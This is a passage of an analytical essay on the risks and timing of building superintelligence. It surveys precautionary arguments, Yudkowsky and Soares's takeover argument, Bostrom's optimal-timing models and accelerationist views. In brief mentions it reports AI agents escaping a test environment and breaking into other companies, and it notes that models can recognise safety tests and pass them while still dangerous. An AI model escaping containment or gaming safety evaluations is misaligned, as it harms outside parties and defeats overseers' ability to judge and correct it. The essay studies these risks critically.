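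The objection applies directly to superintelligence. Nick Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without one. But the objection shows only that precaution requires comparing risks, and the comparison may still favour one side. Neil Manson pointed out that cutting carbon emissions could conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. Rendall replies that high emissions are still much more likely to ruin the planet than low ones. The comparison is closer for superintelligence because pandemics and nuclear weapons are real threats. Yet people can do a good deal about those threats without superintelligence, and if they regret waiting, most of them will still be alive to change course.

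Sunstein himself accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought regulators should pay special attention to the worst case, as long as they also weighed the downsides of their precautions. His position therefore doesn't support dismissing precaution about superintelligence altogether.

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other plausible rules of rational choice. Defenders replied that his proof did not cover cases where nobody can assign probabilities. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends the result to many of those cases. These results are a good reason not to treat precaution as a complete theory of decision, but they hardly affect a policy of avoiding a few specific gambles.

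Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, wanted to replace the precautionary principle. His "proactionary principle", first published in 2004, starts from the freedom to innovate, which he called "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must show that the restriction is justified and count the benefits people would lose. He would also treat natural risks on the same terms as technological ones, deal with known harms before hypothetical ones, and keep restrictions proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm.

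Much of this is sensible, and More fairly corrects the strong principle by counting lost benefits. He is probably also right about the burden of proof for most inventions, because people learn what is dangerous by trying things and repairing the damage. That method fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible. More's rule of proportion could justify strict limits on superintelligence, since no possible harm is larger. But giving priority to known harms, as he proposes, would delay those limits until someone had demonstrated the danger, perhaps by being harmed.

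### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Scientists have faced this kind of question before. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release more heat, so the reaction might spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the idea and soon decided it would not happen, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to consult Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project, in person.

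The fullest surviving calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos. A fusion reaction would spread through the air only if the burning region produced energy faster than it lost it, and very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. Since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse in such conditions, the three physicists assumed a rate far higher than they thought likely. Even so, the losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains at every temperature they considered, and a further effect made the real margin wider. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so the physicists who went ahead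 with that test relied on earlier work.

In a 1959 article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, before counting later generations.

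Much of this story is in dispute. Bethe later said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible, not merely improbable. The 1946 report compares energies and gives no probability, and no known calculation produces the figure of three in a million. Still, not everyone was completely at ease. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, probably as a joke. James Conant, a senior official who watched the explosion, recalled that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited.

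Bethe was right about the physics, but a proof that something is impossible is only as reliable as the people who check it. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The chance that the ignition calculation contained such an error was surely greater than zero, and may well have been greater than three in a million.

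Even so, the physicists did what sensible precaution requires. They took a far-fetched danger seriously, made pessimistic assumptions, and found an answer before going ahead. They could do this because they knew which two quantities to compare. Nobody knows the corresponding quantities for superintelligence. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues tried to estimate them using games in which weaker AI systems oversaw stronger ones. At one large gap in ability, the overseers won about half the time in the most favourable game and far less often in the others. Tegmark's group put the chance that a race to AGI would end in loss of control at over 90%, and named this probability the "Compton constant". The figure's reliability depends on how closely those games resemble real oversight, which is much harder to check than the behaviour of nitrogen.

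### Restraint from confident prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, do not base their case on ignorance at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them, so nobody chooses or fully understands what a system ends up pursuing.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things and works around obstacles to get them.
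3. What it pursues will differ from what its developers intended, in ways they cannot predict.
4. A superintelligence could achieve almost any such aim more fully without people, who use resources it could use and might build a rival to it.
5. It would win a conflict with humanity.
6. People would have to get its aims right at the first attempt, because they could not correct a machine that had already defeated them.
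7. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die.

They support step 3 with an analogy. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An observer who knew only that evolution rewards survival and reproduction would not have predicted diet drinks. Step 4, like Bostrom's example of the coffee-fetching robot, requires no malice.

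Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say what a superintelligence would want or how it would win. Their whole argument depends on the claim that the outcome is much easier to predict than the steps leading to it. For example, a beginner playing chess against a leading program can't guess its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, one of the book's online supplements, says that it does not advocate the precautionary principle and is not warning about a fringe risk to be on the safe side. It expresses ardent support for most technology, and even says humanity should build superintelligence someday, after massively improving its understanding. The position is therefore a conditional prohibition, to be enforced by treaty.

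Critics have mostly attacked steps 3, 4 and 6. In a September 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment to catastrophic misalignment. An AI system might have somewhat wrong aims and still prefer a safe bargain with humanity to a risky attempt to seize power. He also thinks evolution is a weak analogy, because evolution had no foresight and could not inspect a brain, whereas developers can test a system in many situations, examine its workings and train it again. Thorstad's point about bank robbery, that someone can want something without being willing to do anything to get it, also applies to step 4.

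Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that step 6 requires a sudden leap in ability, which the book barely argues for. If systems improve gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker ones. Paul Christiano made a related point in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. Even if people must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, they may still be able to learn something beforehand.

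Christiano's distinction seriously weakens step 7's claim to near certainty. OpenAI's escaped agents are a good example, because their failure was alarming, instructive and survivable. But how much developers can learn depends on whether weaker systems reveal the faults that stronger ones will have, which is harder to find out when models recognise tests. Step 5 has attracted less criticism, and the definition of superintelligence makes it hard to deny for a machine that is free to act. The book makes a good case that the danger is large, but not that it is close to certain. Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's confidence but still warns of an AI takeover.

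Finding the book overconfident does not justify carrying on building, though people often treat it as a reason to. Rendall illustrates this with house insurance. One adviser puts the chance of fire at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000, and the owner gives the first a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. The combined chance of fire is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.00046. With about $500,000 at stake, cover is worth about $230 a year, so she should buy it for $200, even though the adviser she trusts more would tell her not to.

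The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, interprets their claim as a 95% risk of extinction, and puts the risk at 1% if they are wrong. Her overall estimate should be 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. To get it below 2%, she would have to be about 99% sure they are wrong.

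## Weighing the risk of extinction against the cost of waiting

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% still has to decide whether that is too high. If waiting did no harm, people should wait for as long as it made superintelligence safer. But people die in the meantime, and superintelligence might have saved them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the best-known attempt to weigh those deaths against the risk of extinction.

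### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics of the race to build it often compare it to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette could put the gun down and go on living, but a patient with advanced heart disease will die soon if she does nothing. Surgery replaces a small daily risk that would almost certainly kill her eventually with a high risk on a single day. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on how dangerous it is, how long she would live if it worked, and whether a better surgeon might become available in time.

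The argument against waiting is that people are already dying, about 170,000 every day, mostly from illness and ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases, make old people young again, and help prevent wars and pandemics.

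The comparison with surgery leaves out future generations. A patient who dies may leave children behind, but if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would come after us. Bostrom omits this loss on purpose. He adopts the person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted on the internet forum LessWrong, he says he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but that this work "might never get done". His results therefore show what would be best if only living people mattered, which may not be best overall.

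### How much risk is worth taking?

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

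Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and not launching gives 40. Launching is better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400,

which is about 97%. If superintelligence could not stop ageing and people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m1 the risk after it, and let q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. Not launching is worth q0/m0 and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1, so launching is better when

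x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom told a critic on LessWrong that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because this model leaves so much out. But the argument also works at much lower risks. If only living people count and the risk is 10%, launching now is better than never launching even if success would only raise average remaining life from 40 years to about 44.5.

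### When to launch

Most opponents of building superintelligence now want to delay it rather than never build it, so the relevant comparison is between building it now and building it later. In Bostrom's next model, people can postpone the launch while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people alive now die before it happens.

Let p be the risk that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose research lowers p at a yearly rate k. For someone now alive, another year of waiting improves her chance of surviving the launch by about k·p. It also brings a risk m0 that she dies first, but this costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is m0·(1 − p). Finally, she gets to live through the year itself, which is worth m1, since one year is that fraction of the long life she hopes for. Setting the gains equal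 to the loss shows that she should wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

The formula follows from the equations in Bostrom's appendix, but the following example is not his. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and remaining life expectancy is 40 years before a launch and 1,400 years after a successful one. Then m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007.

- If k is 0.1, so that the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year, people should launch when it reaches 19%, which takes about 9 years.
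- If k is 1, they should launch when it reaches 2.4%, which takes about 3 years.
- If k is 0.01, the formula gives 69%. The risk is already lower than that, so they should launch at once.

The arithmetic of a single year explains this last, counterintuitive result. At the start, waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of survival by about 1.25 percentage points, because 2.5% of people die and half of them would have survived the launch. When k is 0.1, that year makes the launch almost five points safer, so waiting is well worth it. When k is 0.01, it makes the launch only half a point safer, which is less than the loss from waiting. An early launch is therefore better when progress is slow, because waiting achieves so little, and also when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

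Even so, someone who follows this rule accepts a 19% chance of killing everyone in one case and a 50% chance in another.

The model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A risk of 2.5% a year would kill about 200 million people annually, but about 170,000 people actually die each day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The figures differ because Bostrom gives everyone the same risk of death every year, whereas most people now alive will not die for decades. If we put the actual death rate into the formula and k is 0.1, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, which takes about 20 years instead of 9. This correction doesn't require anyone to care about future generations. The best wait is somewhat shorter than 20 years, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still much longer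 than 9.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then drops some of the model's simplifications. Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as one today. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries they might gain much more than the value of the decades they might lose, so it usually favours waiting. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, people who discount the future will also want that better life to start sooner.

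Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom models this caution by letting each extra year add less value than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics research.

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk starts at 50%.

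| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Discounting, better life and caution about risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

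Bostrom concludes that these changes do not overturn the basic result. That is fair when safety research progresses quickly, but when it progresses slowly, the changes move the best wait from zero to 29 years and back to zero. Nobody knows how fast research will lower the risk, or even how to measure it, so the slow-progress column, where the answer is least stable, may well be the one that applies to us.

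The allowance for caution is also quite small. With the value Bostrom uses, someone would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39% chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. The research behind the value concerns lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence of how much people would care about living for a ninth century.

Some moral philosophers, called prioritarians, think benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it works, and many of them won't live long enough to see better odds.

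What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion, that people should wait considerably longer. On this view, about 70 years make a complete life and further years add little, so the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose most of their lives. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but the patients were deciding only about their own lives, whereas a launch would also put their grandchildren's lives at risk.

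### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, research lowers the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects faster progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could get its help. He assumes that the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months after AGI arrives, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

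With these rates, a pause just after AGI arrives is worth far more than a delay of the same length beforehand. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best plan is to pause once AGI exists, for 1.3 years if the risk is 50% today or for less than four months if it is 20%. If developers could choose when AGI arrives, the best plan at an initial risk of 20% would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which amounts to accelerating until AGI arrives and then slowing down briefly.

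The slogan depends heavily on the assumed burst of safety progress, which is plausible but nobody has measured. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in the results because Bostrom assumes that progress slows at those points. If researchers learned less from a finished system than he expects, or took three years to learn it, the best pause would change.

The slogan also works only if a ship in harbor is safe. A system can do damage before anybody decides to launch it, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies from inside a test environment. Bostrom's model of safety testing has a similar weakness. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a very dangerous system would fail most of them, but a system that recognised the tests might pass them all.

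Finally, a pause requires someone who is able to carry it out. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that this lead is only a few months. He also warns that pauses can go wrong in many ways, for example by driving research into secret programmes.

### When the prize is money

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the prospect of longer lives, and an economic model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) shows how much. Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

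Jones assumes at first that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. On his scale, a 10% rise in income adds 0.1, and a year of life at today's income is worth 6. In the first year, the AI adds 0.1, and its 1% chance of killing everyone creates an expected loss of 0.06, so it is worth running. But as people get richer, their lives become worth more. After 40 years, a year of life is worth 10, so the expected loss equals the gain of 0.1 and the AI should be stopped. Survivors would be about 55 times richer by then, but there is a one-in-three chance that the AI would already have killed everyone.

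The answer is very different if the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer. Under another standard assumption in economics, no amount of wealth could raise welfare by more than a sixth above its present level. People should then stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run about a 4% risk of extinction. This assumption is probably closer to how most people in rich countries feel, since few of them would accept a one-in-three risk of death for any amount of money.

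As Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life, at least healthy ones, lose value more slowly than extra money does. So the promise of abundance is a weak reason to risk extinction, and anyone who argues for haste needs to show that superintelligence would greatly extend lives.

### Counting future generations

The impersonal view turns most of this around, and Bostrom himself wrote the classic argument for it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he pointed out that a civilisation spread across many galaxies could support vastly more people than the earth, so every year of delay in reaching that stage costs an enormous number of possible lives. This sounds like an argument for speed. But such a civilisation could last for billions of years. If it lasted for one billion, a delay of ten million years would cost only 1%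 of its future, so reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify the delay. (This assumes that extinction would waste that future, which people who welcome AI successors may deny.)

The 2003 paper also noted that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to hurry. The 2026 paper develops that point in detail, so it is less of a reversal than it seems.

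A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how much the two views differ. Suppose that nuclear war, plagues and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. If all that matters is that humanity survives, people should launch when the risk from launching has fallen to s/(s + k), where s is the yearly risk from those dangers. This rule is almost the same as before, but the harm from waiting is now the chance that humanity dies out rather than the chance that a particular person dies. The table again starts from a risk of 50%.

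| Yearly rate at which risk falls (k) | Wait if only living people count | Wait if humanity's survival is all that counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |

The views disagree most when safety research is slow. Someone who counts only people alive today would launch without waiting for the research, because it would come too late to help them, while someone who counts future generations would wait for more than a lifetime. Such a long wait depends on the other dangers being small. If they came to 1% a year and k was 0.01, someone who counts future generations would also favour launching at once.

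In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests an even more patient approach, in which humanity first makes itself safe from existential risks and then begins a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. This might last for centuries, but Ord thinks it would be time well spent because humanity could have billions of years ahead of it.

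Ord's proposal addresses what people should want from superintelligence in the first place, which Bostrom's models leave out. But if the reflection postponed radical life extension for even a century, nearly everyone now alive would die without it, a drawback that is easy to miss when thinking about billions of years. Those people might fairly ask why they should give up their lives for people who may never exist. The best reply is that people could keep looking for ways to slow ageing while they decided what to do about superintelligence.

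### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility. Bostrom can say that he is only calculating what follows from one moral view, while readers think he has argued for speed. Häggström has nightmares about policymakers reading it that way. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he also states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, which is doubtful unless only people now alive count morally. Häggström's complaint about presentation is fair, but it doesn't challenge the calculations.

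Häggström also disputes the assumption that well-being can stand in for what people want. He thinks ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want haste for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that this leaves out anyone who cares about generations not yet born. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told another critic that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

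Other commenters there questioned the assumption that everyone would share the benefits. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom treats most questions about who benefits as outside the scope of his paper, but this one affects his central result. The objection is strongest against his argument about the worst off, who would be the last to get an expensive treatment.

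The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. One commenter feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If centuries of misery would be as bad as centuries of good life would be good, each percentage point of probability of misery offsets one point of probability of success. A 5% chance of such misery would then lower the 97% threshold to about 87%, because five points go to misery and another five points of success are needed to offset it. The objection would be decisive only for someone who thinks lasting misery is nearly as likely as success.

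A more awkward objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% live 1,400 years then scores the same as taking a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. Nearly everybody would find the killing monstrous, yet it is better in one way, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that choosing people to kill by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people very unequal. The first part of this reply is weak, because launching a machine that will probably kill everyone is more than letting technology advance. The objection shows that expected years of life cannot be all that matters.

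Under this rule people would eventually launch, because the rule depends on the risk, which keeps falling until it reaches the launch level. A commenter had worried that they never would, since each year's population would have the same 40 years left and so the same reason to wait.

Several critics asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a much longer life. Bostrom accepts that the answer matters a great deal. If people became confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since no more people would die in that time than die in less than ten years today. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. On LessWrong he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That is a good reason to use specialised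 AI to study ageing now, because success would mean far fewer deaths while waiting for superintelligence to be made safe.

Most critics, however, attacked the assumption that only existing people count. One commenter applied the same reasoning to an earlier generation. If an alchemist in 1500 had offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all, people following the simple model would have drunk it, and none of us would have been born. Bostrom answered that he does not claim this person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations.

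The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any, which seems right. The evidence about what people think is mixed. A defender of Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But many more saw it that way when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future.

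The best time to launch depends heavily on how much people care about the future. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt Bostrom's basic model for people who are almost entirely selfish but would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person should launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19%, and can expect to live for another 1,120 years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice should wait 11 years, until the risk is about 6%, and can still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

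## Progress as a duty: techno-optimism and effective accelerationism

Bostrom's case for haste is a calculation about superintelligence. Many accelerationists start from a broader belief that people have a duty to advance technology in general, and that AI is the most important case. They give four main reasons: technology has a good record, delay kills people, stagnation is dangerous, and nature favours growing intelligence. These arguments often appear together but rest on different premises.

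### The record so far

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, writes that inventions solved the problem of darkness with electric light, starvation with the Green Revolution, and pandemics with vaccines. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. Since everyone else gets the rest, Andreessen calls innovation inherently philanthropic.

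He is mostly right about the past. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and fewer than one in 25 do now. His example of excessive caution, nuclear power, is also a good one, since the coal that countries burned instead has killed far more people than reactor accidents have.

But the record is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who looks will find that humanity has survived everything so far. Near misses are better evidence and less comforting. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and a war may have been avoided because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm.

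Technology's good record is also partly due to people correcting mistakes. Governments took lead out of petrol and banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Andreessen lists "risk management" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he is fighting, though both are part of how people correct such mistakes. The dispute over superintelligence is about whether people could still correct a mistake after making it. Andreessen says that people "will always be the masters of technology", which assumes they could without showing it.

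Nielsen accepts that people have handled the problems of technology surprisingly well, but doubts that this will last. As our understanding of nature deepens, it gives small groups more power to do harm as well as good. He worries that someone will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method of causing a catastrophe. People are bad at foreseeing such dangers. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

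Nordhaus's figure also supports Andreessen's case less than he thinks. A company that keeps a small share of the benefits may also bear a small share of the harm. It can lose only what it owns, which is very little compared with what humanity would lose in a catastrophe, so the market gives it too little reason to avoid one.

### Is delay a kind of killing?

Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cost lives, and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word, because it means killing someone on purpose, and people who want a delay are trying to save lives. But they could still be responsible for the deaths. The charge runs:

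1. Advanced AI would save many people who will otherwise die.
2. People who delay it know this.
3. Knowingly letting people die is as bad as killing them, other things being equal.
4. So delaying advanced AI is as bad as killing the people it would have saved.

The third premise is that there is no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot defended the difference with two cases. Most people think that a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may leave one person elsewhere without help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road in order to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both cases. Foot argued that the cases differ because our claim not to be harmed is stronger than our claim to be helped.

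James Rachels disagreed. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who comes to do the same but instead watches the boy slip, hit his head and drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. But his cases show only that letting someone die can be as bad as killing when the motive is vile and the rescue would be easy.

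A company that decides not to build superintelligence at most allows deaths, but a government that stops a willing company does something more serious, because it blocks a rescue. Someone who holds back a swimmer on her way to a drowning child cannot say that he merely let the child die. This is the best version of Andreessen's charge, but it matters whether the rescuer would endanger others on the way. A police officer may stop an ambulance from racing through a crowded market, even if the patient inside then dies, because the patient has no right to be saved at that risk to other people.

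If the difference between doing and allowing matters, it mostly favours restraint, because builders whose machine killed everyone would have done the killing. If the difference doesn't matter, the charge of murder adds nothing, and we have to compare the deaths on each side. Less than 0.8% of people alive die each year, so a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would, in expectation, save more living people than would die because of it, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death in that year. If a delay achieved nothing, the people who imposed it would bear serious responsibility for the deaths it caused.

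The third premise also implies far more wrongdoing than Andreessen would want to accept. An investor who puts money into computer games could have spent it on malaria nets. If letting people die were as bad as killing them, he would be no better than a killer, even if he supported faster AI development.

### Stagnation and the time of perils

Andreessen ends his manifesto with a line about the duty to be optimistic, which he takes from the physicist David Deutsch and which echoes the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch's own argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is more careful than the manifesto. He holds that people can bring about any change the laws of physics allow if they know how, so evils such as disease persist because we do not yet know enough. He also argues that because new problems will always arise and nobody can foresee them all, a society that stops learning will eventually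 meet one it can't solve.

Deutsch, who does not claim that people are bound to succeed, thinks we should judge institutions by how well they find and remove errors. That standard is a problem for anyone who wants to build superintelligence quickly, because a machine beyond human control might be an error that nobody could remove. Learning to control such a machine also adds to knowledge, and nothing in Deutsch's argument implies that it should come second.

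Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, turned the worry about stagnation into a mathematical model. In the version he wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which humanity passes through that level. Total risk is then

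X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Greater speed makes X smaller because people spend less time at each dangerous level. For example, suppose humanity has to pass through a stage where the risk is 0.1% a year. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. At twice the speed it is about 2.5%. If people stop in the middle and stay there, they have about an even chance of lasting 700 years, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

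This helps only if later technology is safer. The model's second part gives a reason to expect that. As people get richer, they value extra spending less and staying alive more, so they give up more income for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Many writers call this dangerous period the "time of perils", and faster growth ends it sooner. But the benefit can be small. In one worked example, a sudden ten-year leap raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%.

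The argument works well for a danger like nuclear arsenals, which threaten people for as long as they exist, but much less well for the danger of inventing something. In conference slides on the same model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) call this second kind transition risk and give the example of building an AI with unknown effects. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^z but halves the number of years, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(z−1). Speed therefore makes no difference if z is 1, but doubling it doubles the total risk if z is 2. Nobody knows the value of z for superintelligence, but it would be above 1 if developers in a hurry cut corners.

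The model also assumes that governments respond sensibly to risk and that safety technology speeds up along with everything else. If safety improves only with time, faster progress can reduce a fair chance of survival to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that they have made a case against regulation, and they distance themselves from Andreessen by name. In their model, growth makes people safer partly through strict regulation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from similar models that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, a point accelerationists seldom mention.

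In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. The business newsletter 2PM treated this as an argument against a pause, writing in *Strategy* (2026), "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But a rate above zero may still be well below today's, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, in a passage that 2PM quotes, that faster growth can increase transition risk.

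The economist Li Gan applies the same distinction to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan points out that slowing down does not by itself make the next step safer, and adds months in which existing models can do damage. It helps only if people use the time for safety research that works. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety first, and then follow its original path some months late. Because computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips to repeat the path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety work. A policy of this kind lowers the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The figures rely on forecasters' judgements and on the assumption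 that safety research is reasonably productive, which nobody has measured.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) warns that AI progress depends on heavy investment that a pause would probably end. Superintelligence might then never arrive, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate existential risk. This is a real drawback of a badly planned pause. But wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving, so a long delay is more likely than a permanent halt.

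### The will of the universe

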